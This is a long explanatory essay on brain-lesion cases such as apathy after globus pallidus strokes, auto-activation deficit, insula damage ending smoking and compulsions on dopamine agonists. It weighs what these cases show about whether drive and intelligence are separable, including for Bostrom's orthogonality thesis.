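# What brain lesions can and cannot show about whether drive and intelligence are separable

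## Background: the question and four meanings of "separable"

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged the globus pallidus, a small structure deep in the brain, on both sides. He moved normally and his IQ was in the normal range. But he lost his job, never applied for unemployment benefit, and spent most of each day sitting at home until his flatmates came back and cooked.

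Cases like KD's bear on an old question: whether the ability to think well and whatever moves a person to act are one thing or two. Intelligence here means the ability to reason and solve problems. Drive means whatever makes an agent start and sustain action without being told to. Brain damage provides the most direct human evidence on whether the two are separable, and the same cases come up in arguments about whether a very capable AI system could want nothing. How much they prove depends on what "separable" means. The word has at least four meanings in these discussions, and a case can settle one without settling the others.

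### Lesions and dissociations

A lesion is a localised area of damage in the brain. Strokes, tumours, head injuries, surgery and lack of oxygen can all cause lesions. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, a review of patients who lost their motivation, mentions a more unusual case in which the damage followed a wasp sting.

Researchers cannot choose where a stroke falls, so they reason backwards from the patient. A scan shows where the damage is, and tests show which abilities have dropped, usually by comparison with healthy people. When one ability has dropped and another has not, researchers call the pattern a single dissociation. For example, the patient KD scored 8 out of 12 on the initiative and interest parts of an apathy questionnaire, where anything above 4 is abnormal, while his verbal and non-verbal IQ stayed normal.

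A double dissociation needs a second patient with the reverse pattern, which here means plenty of initiative and poor reasoning. The second patient helps rule out the possibility that the first did worse on one task only because it was more demanding than the other, and almost any damage would have impaired performance on it.

### The loop between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia

KD's strokes damaged the globus pallidus, which is part of the basal ganglia. The basal ganglia are a group of structures beneath the cortex that work with the frontal lobes to select and energise action. Signals travel in a loop from the frontal cortex to the striatum, where they enter the basal ganglia, then to the globus pallidus and on to the thalamus, in the middle of the brain, which relays them back to the frontal cortex.

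Chereau and Underwood (2026), in *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us*, describe five such parallel loops, grouped as motor, associative and limbic. The motor loops serve movement, the associative ones planning and goal-directed learning, and the limbic loop emotion and reward. The limbic loop starts from the anterior cingulate cortex and neighbouring areas on the inner and lower surfaces of the frontal lobes and runs through the lower parts of the striatum and pallidum. Many accounts attribute lost drive to a problem in this loop. KD's case fits them reasonably well, since the part of the pallidum that his strokes damaged most has stronger connections to those frontal areas than to the motor cortex.

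Within a loop, activity can take a direct or an indirect route. On the direct route, the cortex excites cells in the striatum, which inhibit the inner segment of the globus pallidus. The inner segment normally inhibits the thalamus, so when its activity drops, the thalamus can excite the cortex. On the indirect route, striatal cells inhibit the outer segment of the globus pallidus, which then inhibits the subthalamic nucleus less. The subthalamic nucleus, a small neighbouring cluster of cells, therefore excites the inner segment more. The inner segment then inhibits the thalamus more strongly, making the cortex less active.

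Dopamine shifts the balance between the routes. Cells in the midbrain release it into the striatum, where it excites the direct route through one type of receptor (D1) and inhibits the indirect route through another (D2). Both effects tend to make the cortex more active. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* calls dopamine the "fuel" of the system, but Chereau and Underwood also describe a role in learning. Dopamine cells fire in bursts when an outcome is better than expected and pause when it is worse, and on one current theory these signals mark which actions are worth repeating. If that is right, dopamine helps a person to act now and also helped them to learn what they already know, which complicates the question of whether drive and intelligence are separable.

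KD's eye movements suggest what is missing when the limbic loop fails. Adam and colleagues asked people to look as fast as possible at a target on the left or right, and paid them for speed on one side only. Healthy volunteers were slightly faster towards the rewarded side (206 milliseconds against 219), while KD took almost the same time for both (235 against 236). Levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, restored part of his sensitivity to reward. A drug that acts directly on dopamine receptors restored more, and his apathy eased. A scan had already shown that his dopamine supply to the striatum was intact, so the drugs were presumably compensating for damage further along the loop. The treatment does not always work. In *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019) describe LD, a young man with a similar loss of initiative who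 showed no change when his levodopa was raised to 750 milligrams a day.

The wiring diagram is a simplification. Taken literally, it predicts that destroying the inner segment of the globus pallidus should free the thalamus from inhibition and make a person more active. KD's damage was mostly in the inner segment, but he became much less active. So the diagram helps identify which structures belong together, but it doesn't reliably predict the effects of damaging one of them.

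The case for treating them as one system is that damage at different points produces much the same symptoms. The athymhormia review describes the syndrome after small strokes in the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum) or the thalamus, and after damage to the pallidum. One of its patients had a stroke in the right caudate and, several years later, another in the frontal white matter on the other side. The patient lost motivation only after the second stroke, when the loop had been broken in both halves of the brain. Still, most people with a lesion in roughly the right area do not develop the syndrome. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia*, a review of published cases, found marked loss of initiative in 28% of patients with caudate lesions and 10% of those with lesions of the lentiform nucleus, which comprises the putamen and the globus pallidus.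 According to *Context, emotion, and the strategic pursuit of goals*, fibres from the cortex also spread across large volumes of the striatum and cross between the territories of the five loops, so damage to "the motivation loop" may well disturb the loops that serve planning.

### What "drive" covers

Clinicians traditionally rank loss of drive on a single scale from mild to severe (Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens, 2020, *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*). A person with apathy, the mildest form, still starts things and reacts to major events, but less often and for less time. A person with abulia, the middle form, is passive and slow and says little. A person with akinetic mutism, the most severe form, is awake and physically able to move but hardly moves or speaks. It remains unclear whether these are grades of one disorder or separate disorders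 (*Disorders of diminished motivation*). None of them is the same as depression. Totuk and Şahin (2025), in *Apathy in Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, describe the apathetic patient as "not sad, just indifferent", and KD scored below the depressed range on three depression scales.

A severity scale ranks patients by how little they do, but two patients can do equally little for different reasons. It helps to split drive into initiation and goal content. Initiation is starting an action or a train of thought without an outside prompt. Goal content is what a person wants, whether or not they act on it. Someone who means all week to ring a friend and never does has a problem with initiation, while the goal content of someone who no longer cares about the friend has changed.

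Clinicians see both kinds of loss. Palmisano and colleagues describe patients who talk readily about their plans and know what they want to do, but cannot get started. The athymhormia review describes a retired police officer whose wants themselves seem to have faded. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. The same review describes a 60-year-old professor who, before his illness, had started work as early as three in the morning. Afterwards he had lost his appetite and enthusiasm but still did some teaching, and explained that "I do things just because I ought to". He evidently kept his sense of duty, but it isn't obvious whether to count that as a surviving goal.

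### Measuring intelligence in patients

"Normal intelligence" in these reports usually means a normal score on an IQ test or something like it. Test-makers scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. The verbal part of a standard IQ test covers things like word meanings and general knowledge, and the performance part uses puzzles. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test that needs almost no language, the person picks the piece that completes a pattern. Neuropsychologists add tests of executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and stay on task. In letter fluency, for instance, the person produces as many words as possible that begin with a given letter.

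LD's results show how such scores can indicate a dissociation. He was 26 when his heart stopped after a heroin overdose, and after waking from the coma he did not start any activity on his own. Fifteen months later he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, which is about average. On letter fluency he produced 3 words, 2.6 standard deviations below the healthy mean of 16 (standard deviation 5). His reasoning about patterns looks spared, but his ability to produce words looks badly impaired.

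His verbal IQ of 79 is harder to interpret. It is 1.4 standard deviations below average, and LD had left school after eight years. The norms compare him with other people, so they don't show whether the overdose lowered his score or it was always that low. For the same reason, a patient whose score falls from 125 to 105 still counts as "normal" despite having lost a good deal.

All of these tests also suit patients without initiative, because an examiner sets each question and waits for an answer. The professor answered well when asked and had what the review calls a high level of intellectual functioning, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, where the person must discover an unstated sorting rule by guessing. After 50 trials he had not found the first rule. He may have failed because his reasoning was impaired, or because this test requires more initiative from the patient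 than most do.

### Four meanings of "separable"

With those terms in place, the claim that drive and intelligence are separable could mean any of the following.

- Separate damage: an injury can knock out one and leave the other. A car with a dead starter motor may have a perfectly good engine.
- Separate operation: intelligence can run while drive is absent. A stone arch goes on standing after the builders take away the timber frame that held it up.
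- Separate acquisition: a mind can come to have intelligence without having drive. People learn to read a foreign language without learning to speak it.
- Free combination: any goal can go with any level of intelligence. A manufacturer can paint any model of car any colour.

These are distinct claims, and each step down the list needs a further argument. Good evidence for separate damage therefore does not establish the rest by itself.

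First, separate damage does not establish separate operation, which requires intelligence to work with no drive present, whether the patient's own or supplied by someone else. A normal IQ after a stroke does not show that. The driver of the car with the dead starter can still start the engine by letting the car roll downhill. Similarly, the examiner in a test session supplies the initiation that the patient lacks, so the session shows intelligence working with someone else's prompting. Lesions are also rarely complete. KD's strokes spared part of the inner segment on both sides, and a weak remnant of drive might be enough to get a person through a one-minute puzzle but far too little to get them to the benefits office.

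Even if separate operation were true, separate acquisition would remain an open question, just as the finished arch stands without the frame that was needed to build it. A person who goes deaf at fifty can go on speaking, although they learned to speak by hearing. The professor's lesions came at about sixty, after a career of very early mornings. He may have built up his knowledge and habits of reasoning because he wanted things for decades, and no test score from after the stroke could rule that out. Dopamine's role in learning suggests a possible mechanism, since the system that failed in these patients may be part of the system through which they had learned.

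Separate acquisition would not imply free combination either. If somebody grew up highly intelligent with no drive at all, that would show that a clever mind without goals is possible. Free combination is the claim that clever minds with goals could have almost any goals. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* discusses philosophers who think that any agent, simply by being an agent, must respect other agents' freedom and well-being, or that sufficiently intelligent beings would necessarily behave morally. Someone with such a view could accept that a goalless intelligence is possible and still deny that a brilliant agent could have cruelty as its only aim.

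The inference also fails in the other direction, since free combination could hold while separate operation and separate acquisition were both false. A manufacturer can paint a car any colour, but every painted car has some colour. Similarly, any goal might fit with any level of intelligence even if no intelligence can run, or develop, without some goal.

### The orthogonality thesis

In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, a well-known version of free combination is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose sole final goal is to count the grains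 of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions that Bostrom lists himself. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complex motivations. For an agent to count as having a set of motivations, they may also need to be properly connected to its decision-making, which takes some processing power. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who defends the thesis, writes that it, "taken literally, is false". He defends a restricted version, which is only that highly intelligent agents can exist with nearly any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

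Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which he distinguishes from rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man's preference may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning how to satisfy it. Intelligence in this sense overlaps with what IQ tests measure but is not identical to it. Planning one's own affairs over months, for example, is a central case of means-ends reasoning, but a test session of a few hours is too short to assess it.

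The thesis is also about what is possible, so a real case can support it by showing that a particular combination exists, but the absence of some combination among humans would be only weak evidence against it. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for someone who knew how to build the intelligence.

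Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where every point is a possible agent. If KD still wanted roughly what he used to want and had merely stopped starting things, he occupies the same point as before his strokes. If he had stopped wanting anything, he has no position on the goal axis and so no place on the graph. Armstrong states in a footnote the underlying assumption that the agents have goals "of course". His rough test for having a goal is that the agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, which a man who sits still until somebody speaks to him does very little.

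A patient who acquired a new goal while his intelligence stayed the same would bear directly on the orthogonality thesis, but on neither reading did this patient do so. People who keep their intellect after brain damage but come to want different things are much closer to such a case. Even they are only further examples from what Bostrom calls the "small and fairly tight cluster" of human minds.

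## Loss of initiation: patients who act when asked and do little when left alone

Auto-activation deficit is a loss of self-started action and thought that goes away while someone is prompting the patient. Neurologists have also called it psychic akinesia, athymhormia and loss of psychic self-activation. Patients with the purest form can still do nearly everything they could before if someone asks them to.

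### The first patients

In 1968 a healthy young man developed encephalopathy, a widespread disturbance of the brain, after a wasp sting. The Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described him in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). He had some involuntary movements, but the mental changes disabled him more. He had strong compulsions without the anxiety or doubt that usually accompany them, and what Laplane and colleagues called a "mental vacuum". A second patient, who had carbon monoxide poisoning, was completely inactive but acted properly on command.

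By 1984 Laplane's group had described three patients who had normal intellectual capacities and mild or no movement problems after toxic damage to the brain. They did almost nothing when left alone, but they acted when someone stimulated them. CT scans showed lesions on both sides of the basal ganglia, mainly in the globus pallidus. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues later reported eight patients with inertia and preserved intellect after poisoning or lack of oxygen. Their lesions seemed to lie within the lentiform nuclei, although two also had general shrinkage of the brain. Poisons and lack of oxygen affect the whole brain, so these early cases are weaker evidence about location than small strokes like KD's.

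*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* retells the case of a 19-year-old woman from a village in Corsica, one of three carbon monoxide patients whom Ali-Chérif and colleagues saw in Marseille. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest before going home. She was still sitting there after sunset. On another day she lay down under a beach umbrella, stayed there as the shade moved off her, and got badly sunburnt. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, which seems to describe the same woman, adds that she felt the heat but did not try to get out of it.

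Ali-Chérif and colleagues noted that these patients performed any activity correctly once the outside stimulus was strong enough to start it, but tended to stop when the stimulus stopped. Another patient in the athymhormia review, a 58-year-old travelling salesman with two small strokes in the thalamus, stayed in bed every morning until someone encouraged him to get up and dress. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day. In some cases in the review, even an outside stimulus failed to produce the appropriate behaviour.

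Some of these patients did start activities without being asked, even if the activities were pointless. Two of Laplane's three patients from 1984 had repetitive behaviours resembling compulsions, and one of his first two patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, though nobody had asked him to count. Later patients had the inertia without the compulsions, which suggests that the two are separate effects of damage to the same region.

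### An empty mind

Many patients say that their minds are as idle as their bodies. The professor whose strokes had damaged both caudate nuclei would sit motionless in front of his neurologist, waiting for the first question. In seven years of follow-up, he never began the conversation. When the neurologist asked what he had been thinking about during the silence, he always answered that he had been thinking of nothing: "no idea, no question, no thought at all". The retired police officer and the salesman gave similar accounts.

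If these reports are accurate, the patients don't use their intelligence between prompts. But the only evidence is what the patients say, and recalling what you were thinking a minute ago takes a little initiative. A patient might answer "nothing" because he doesn't bother to search his memory.

Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) describes work in which Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues in Paris woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Patients whose minds were blank by day could still report dreams. The researchers attribute this to a "bottom-up" process, in which deeper parts of the brain activate the cortex without the dreamer having to start anything. If they are right, the patients can still produce thoughts and mainly lack a trigger for them. The result also makes their daytime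 reports of blankness more believable, since it shows that they can describe what is in their minds when something is there. But dreaming is different from reasoning, so the result doesn't show that a patient could work through a problem unprompted.

Mr. M, the subject of the magazine article, seems to have gone on thinking after he stopped acting. He dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, then stopped and sank. According to the article, he realised that he was drowning and knew that a few strong kicks would bring him up, but he did not kick until he saw his daughter coming to save him. Doctors found two large tumours, one of them pressing on his basal ganglia. He apparently reasoned soundly about how to save himself, without anyone asking him to. But this is a journalist's account of what he remembered thinking early in his illness, and running out of air is itself a powerful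 stimulus. At most, it suggests that self-started thought and self-started action can fail to different degrees.

### Squeezing for money

Someone who can act, and who apparently feels the heat of the sun, may fail to move into the shade because the damage affects incentive motivation, the process that turns an expected reward into effort. Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested this hypothesis in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008) by asking people to squeeze a hand grip in two tasks. In the instructed task, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the incentive task, they could win different amounts of money, and what they won depended on how hard they squeezed. Nobody specified a force, so they had to decide how hard to squeeze based on the money.

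Meanwhile the experimenters measured skin conductance. People sweat slightly when something stirs them emotionally, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. The measurement therefore gives some indication of whether a person reacts emotionally to a sum of money, regardless of what they then do.

Thirteen patients with auto-activation deficit took part, all with damage to the striatum and pallidum on both sides. The comparison group was thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Parkinson's reduces dopamine in the striatum and often causes apathy, so the comparison shows whether auto-activation deficit involves more than a shortage of dopamine.

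The two groups did equally well at matching their force to the instructions, and their skin conductance responses to the money were similar. But in the incentive task, the patients with Parkinson's varied their force with the sum at stake, while those with auto-activation deficit did not.

The patients succeeded in the instructed task, so neither weak muscles nor an inability to produce different levels of force can explain the result. Their skin responses make it unlikely that they were simply unmoved by the money. This leaves Schmidt and colleagues' conclusion that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

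The missing step also does not seem to be a piece of reasoning. In *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007) showed healthy people sums of money in a way that sometimes left them unable to report the amount. They still squeezed harder for larger sums, and brain scans linked the effect to a region at the base of the forebrain. If healthy people can adjust their effort to a sum without knowing what it is, a patient's failure to do so is probably not just a failure to reason about the money. This is some of the better evidence that drive involves a process distinct from working out what would be worth doing.

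Parkinson's can itself affect motivation, so patients who respond like people with Parkinson's may not be responding normally. With thirteen people in each group, the experimenters could easily have missed a moderate difference in skin conductance. A sweat response also shows that something is arousing, but not necessarily that the person wants it.

The experiment also suggests that prompting does not make these patients fully normal. Experimenters told them when to squeeze, but their effort still did not depend on what they stood to gain.

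### KD's eye movements

The experiments on KD address the same problem in a single patient and also test a treatment. Before his strokes, he had been outgoing and keen on listening to music. Afterwards, he moved to a new flat and never set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered".

In addition to the test in which he moved his eyes no faster towards a rewarded target than towards an unrewarded one, Adam and colleagues gave him a "traffic lights" task. A light turned from red to amber to green, and at green he had to look at a target to one side as quickly as possible. The reward in pence was

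150 × e^(−t/100),

where t is the time in milliseconds between the green light and the eye movement. Moving exactly at green would earn 150p, moving 100 milliseconds later about 55p, and moving 250 milliseconds later about 12p. Moving before green cost a flat 10p.

It takes about 200 milliseconds to start an eye movement, so anyone who waited for the green light earned around 20p at best. To earn more, a person had to commit to the movement during amber and guess when amber would end. Amber lasted 750 milliseconds on average but varied from trial to trial, so guessing sometimes led to a fine. Since the fine was small and the possible gain large, it paid to guess fairly often.

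Healthy men of about KD's age did so. Of their responses, 42% were early, meaning too soon to be reactions to the green light. Half of these came before the light turned green and incurred the fine, and the other half earned the larger rewards. Only 8% of KD's responses were early. The healthy men's share of early responses also rose during the session, from about 31% in the first hundred trials to 45% in the third. KD's share was 8% in the first hundred and 7% in the last, so he showed no sign of learning.

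It is hard to tell whether KD failed to learn or failed to try. Only 2.2% of his movements, about 11 in 500 trials, were successful anticipations, so he rarely saw how well anticipation was rewarded. If he did not learn because he rarely tried, a lack of initiation was enough to stop a man with a normal IQ from learning something that the others learned within the hour.

In a session one hour after a single dose of levodopa, KD's early movements rose from 14% at the start to 43% by the end. Six healthy men who repeated the task an hour later without taking the drug showed no significant change. Twelve others took levodopa and a placebo a week apart, without knowing which was which, and the drug did not significantly change their speed or winnings. KD also began to favour the rewarded side in the other test within the first forty trials. He then took levodopa for months, had four weeks without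 medication, and started ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors.

| | Early movements in the traffic lights task | Winnings per trial | Time to reach rewarded / unrewarded side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy men | 42% | 18p | 206 / 219 ms |
| KD, untreated | 8% | 14p | 235 / 236 ms |
| KD, after 12 to 24 weeks on levodopa | 33% | 23p | 206 / 242 ms |
| KD, after four weeks off medication | close to untreated level | 14p | no significant difference |
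| KD, on ropinirole | 45% | 27p | 183 / 208 ms |

On ropinirole, KD won as much as the best healthy volunteer. He talked more spontaneously, took more interest in what was happening around him, and found a job. His apathy score fell from 8 to 4, which is within the normal range.

KD is only one patient, and the drug may not explain all of his improvement. He and his doctors knew what he was taking, and only the healthy volunteers had a placebo comparison, so expecting the drug to help may have contributed. He could also have found a job for other reasons. He took ropinirole last, after months of practice at the tasks, so practice may have improved his performance.

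The eye movements are better evidence of a drug effect than the job. Practice should speed up movements to both sides, but on levodopa KD got faster towards the rewarded side and slightly slower towards the other. During the month without medication, he was still generally faster than before treatment, which looks like an effect of practice, but his preference for the rewarded side disappeared. Spontaneous recovery would not explain that reversal, and Riveros and colleagues note that earlier long-term studies found little recovery of self-started action. Adam and colleagues raise the possibility that KD avoided early movements because he disliked risk, but the test with a rewarded side carried no fines, and without medication he was insensitive to reward there too. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that dopamine drugs changed how KD responded to reward, but much less certain that they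 would help other patients.

KD changed within an hour, which is probably too short a time for a brain to rebuild a lost ability. So he presumably still had most of what he needed to respond to reward, and the strokes had prevented him from using it. The experiments cannot show at what stage his response was blocked. Adam and colleagues describe KD as insensitive to reward, but they did not measure his skin conductance. He may have been like Schmidt's patients, whose bodies responded to money even though it did not affect their effort, or his body may not have responded to it at all.

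### How a weak signal fails to start an action

The most influential explanation comes from the neurologists Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* (2006). They divide apathy into three types. In the first, emotion no longer connects with behaviour. In the second, the person has trouble working out a plan. The third and most severe is auto-activation deficit, and most patients with it have damage to the inner part of the globus pallidus on both sides.

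On this account, the basal ganglia in a healthy brain amplify the signal relevant to what the person should do next and pass it to the frontal cortex, which has to distinguish it from other activity there. When the output of the basal ganglia is damaged, the signal loses this amplification and reaches the frontal cortex too weak to stand out. The person then has difficulty selecting an action, starting it, keeping it going or switching to another.

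A request from another person can prompt these patients to act because it is strong to begin with. *Drowning Mr. M* suggests that speech reaches the frontal lobe through the language areas of the cortex, so it can set off an action even when the basal ganglia do not.

The account may also help to explain why KD became less active when the standard wiring diagram predicts the opposite. If the frontal cortex depends on one signal being stronger than the others, releasing all of them from inhibition at once would not help, because it would not make any one of them stand out.

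Some scans fit this explanation. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues used PET to measure how much energy different parts of the brain were using in seven of their eight patients. The prefrontal cortex was less active than the rest of the brain. This is weaker support than it looks, because the prefrontal cortex may be less active just because a person is not planning anything.

Other scans fit less well. The retired police officer had reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia but no significant change in the cortex. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, also found no loss of blood flow in the cortex of a patient with auto-activation deficit after strokes in both thalami and the right putamen. That patient had problems with executive function and produced false memories as well, so the case is not a clean test. Normal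 blood flow also does not rule out a weak signal, because blood flow is a crude measure of a region's activity.

The athymhormia review proposes instead that the main fault is a break between feeling and action: the patient can no longer convert the emotional value of something into movement or thought. The limbic loop normally drives the motor and associative loops, so when it stops, they stop too, although they are undamaged. The review's best evidence is the salesman with the thalamic strokes. He initially had problems with memory and abstract reasoning as well, but these gradually disappeared over twelve months while his inertia remained. If an underactive frontal cortex had caused both, one would expect them to improve together. Frontal underactivity could still have contributed to his inertia, though, because blood flow to part of his medial frontal cortex stayed low throughout.

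Schmidt's grip experiment seems to favour the rival account, since it found that emotional evaluation was disconnected from effort. Levy and Dubois would class this as a different type of apathy, yet the patients had auto-activation deficit. The types probably overlap in patients because lesions often cross the boundaries between loops. The two explanations are also compatible, since the value of a reward could be one of the signals that the basal ganglia amplify. On either explanation, the damage removes some process that starts an action, rather than the ability to work out which action would be good.

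### What the patients show about separability

These cases support the claim that drive can be damaged separately from intelligence. Neurologists in several cities described the same contrast between what patients can do on request and what they do alone, after strokes as well as poisonings, and experiments with KD, a man with a normal IQ, identified a specific deficit. The contrast is too large to dismiss, although how completely such patients keep their intellect is debatable.

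These cases give almost no support to the claim that goals and intelligence can be freely combined, because the patients did not come to want anything new. They also give no support to the claim that intelligence can be acquired separately from drive, and KD's flat learning curve is, if anything, slight evidence against it.

Whether drive and intelligence can operate separately is harder to judge, because these patients mostly reason when another person gets them started. According to *Drowning Mr. M*, they pass intelligence tests "as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue". When nobody urges them, many report that they think of nothing. If these reports are accurate, they count against separate operation, because thinking stops when the patient has lost drive and nobody else supplies it.

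An examiner supplies only the question, so a patient solving a pattern puzzle still has to compare the pieces, reject the wrong ones and keep going until one fits. Either some drive remains and keeps the patient working, or reasoning can continue without drive once prompted. One way to find out would be to give such patients a single prompt and a problem that takes an hour, and see how far they get.

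## Changed goals: lesions and drugs that alter what people want

Patients with auto-activation deficit stop pursuing nearly everything at once. In other people, a lesion or drug changes one thing they want, so they lose interest in cigarettes, say, or start to gamble, but otherwise live much as before. These cases bear more directly on free combination, the claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence. To support that claim, a case should involve a real change in what the person wants and little change in their intellect. Researchers have usually measured the change in wanting much more carefully than the intellect.

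### Smokers who lost the urge

The insula is an area of cortex folded into the groove on the side of the brain. It receives signals from the gut, airways and heart, and seems to help produce bodily feelings such as disgust and craving. In a 2007 study of 69 smokers with brain damage, Naqvi and colleagues found that those with damage to the insula were more likely than the others to quit easily and immediately. Addiction researchers had largely overlooked the insula until then, as Ibrahim, Rubin-Kahana and colleagues point out in *The Insula* (2019).

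Many people stop smoking after a stroke because it frightened them, but they still crave cigarettes. Naqvi's group therefore set four conditions, covering desire as well as behavior, for saying that brain damage had disrupted an addiction. The smoker had to have quit within a day of the injury, rated the difficulty of quitting at 1 or 2 out of 7, never started again, and felt no urge to smoke since. Jing, Jing and colleagues (2021) later reused these conditions in *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage*.

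The 2007 study examined past injuries, so it depended on what patients remembered. Later researchers followed smokers from the time of their strokes. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* (Regner, Tregellas and colleagues, 2019) describes one study that followed smokers for a year and again found that insula damage reduced the desire to smoke. Another followed 156 smokers hospitalized with strokes. Those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months, and they had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms.

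A study in Poland found no relation between insula damage and smoking. According to Ibrahim's review, other researchers later suggested that people in Poland were less aware of the harm smoking does. That explanation is a little awkward for the theory that insula damage removes the urge to smoke, because people without the urge would have much less reason to smoke whatever they believed about the dangers, although habit might keep some of them smoking.

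*Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* (Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed scans of 129 smokers from earlier studies of the insula, 67 from Iowa and 62 from Rochester. Of these, 34 met the conditions for losing the addiction, 26 quit without meeting all the conditions, and 69 kept smoking. The 34 had damage in many different places, and no single spot predicted who would lose the urge. But when Joutsa and colleagues used scans of 1,000 healthy people to look up which regions each damaged area normally works with, they found a common pattern of connections that included the insula.

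They also compared patients who lost the urge to smoke with those who kept smoking, and found no significant differences in IQ, executive function, working memory or verbal comprehension. Few studies of changed wants have tested intellect this thoroughly, but only 57 of the patients took the tests, and only after their injuries. If the 57 divided in the same proportions as the whole group, about 15 had lost the addiction and 30 still smoked. With groups of that size, and the usual standard deviation of 15 points, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in IQ only if the true difference was at least about 13 points. Everyone in the comparison also had brain damage, so similar scores could mean that both groups kept their intellect or that both lost some of it.

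In the same paper, Joutsa and colleagues studied 186 people with penetrating head injuries from a study of Vietnam veterans. They mapped the brain connections associated with low scores on a questionnaire about personality traits that predispose people to alcoholism. This map resembled the one for losing the urge to smoke, with a correlation of 0.65 across the brain. Maps for 37 other neuropsychological variables did not resemble the smoking map more than chance would predict. This makes it less likely that the smokers lost the urge as a by-product of some general decline. But because the comparison was between maps of brain connections, not tests of the smokers' abilities, it doesn't show that any particular smoker's abilities survived.

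A general loss of drive could also look like the loss of a specific urge. Jing and colleagues studied 31 heavy smokers after strokes. Ten of the 11 with damage only to the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, lost the addiction, against 2 of the 20 with damage elsewhere. But damage to this region can cause apathy, and an apathetic smoker may stop because he can't be bothered to go out for cigarettes. Jing and colleagues did not report measuring apathy. Their only check on intellect was to exclude people with amnesia or severe aphasia, a loss of language.

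The same difficulty affects a case in their summary of earlier work, in which the patient may have lost much more than the desire for drugs. The patient had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and other drugs for more than ten years, but stopped taking them and no longer got any pleasure from them after a methadone overdose damaged the globus pallidus, which KD's strokes had also damaged.

Experiments on rats suggest that inactivating the insula can weaken nicotine seeking without causing general apathy. Regner and colleagues report that when experimenters inactivated it, the rats sought and took less nicotine but behaved normally towards food.

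Even if the lesions remove a specific urge, they may not change the smokers' goals. Nearly seven in ten smokers want to quit, according to Regner and colleagues. For most smokers, then, the urge already conflicted with what they wanted on reflection, and losing it helped them achieve a goal they already had. Someone who loved cigarettes, saw no reason to stop, and woke from a stroke indifferent to them would be a better example of a changed goal.

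### Compulsions on Parkinson's drugs

Ropinirole, which restored much of KD's initiative, is a dopamine agonist. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for Parkinson's disease, to make movement easier. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues in France followed 411 people who had been diagnosed with Parkinson's within the previous five years, interviewing them every year about impulse control problems, for 3.3 years on average. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that 94 of the 306 people who had no impulse control disorder at the start developed one. The estimated share who would develop a disorder within five years was 52% among people who had ever taken a dopamine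 agonist and 12% among those who never had.

These percentages are estimates because most of the patients had not been in the study for five years. NEJM Clinician describes the 52% as a share of 260 users, but 52% of 260 is 135 people, more than the 94 who developed a disorder in the whole study. The yearly rates are clearer, at 119 new cases per 1,000 person-years among users and 26 among people who never took the drugs.

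Only 46 people had never taken an agonist, so the 12% depends on very few cases. Doctors also give agonists more often to younger patients, who are more prone to these disorders anyway. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller difference in Luxembourg when patients were assessed at a single point in time. In that study, 15.4% of agonist users had symptoms, compared with 6.9% of non-users.

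Two other findings from the French study make it more likely that the drugs cause the compulsions. The risk rose with the dose and with the length of treatment. Among 30 people with a disorder who stopped taking agonists, half no longer had it after a year, though some of them might have recovered without stopping. The British study *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease and RBD* (Baig, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) included second interviews with 28 patients who had compulsive symptoms, at least a year after the first. Half had improved, although only one had given up an agonist completely in between.

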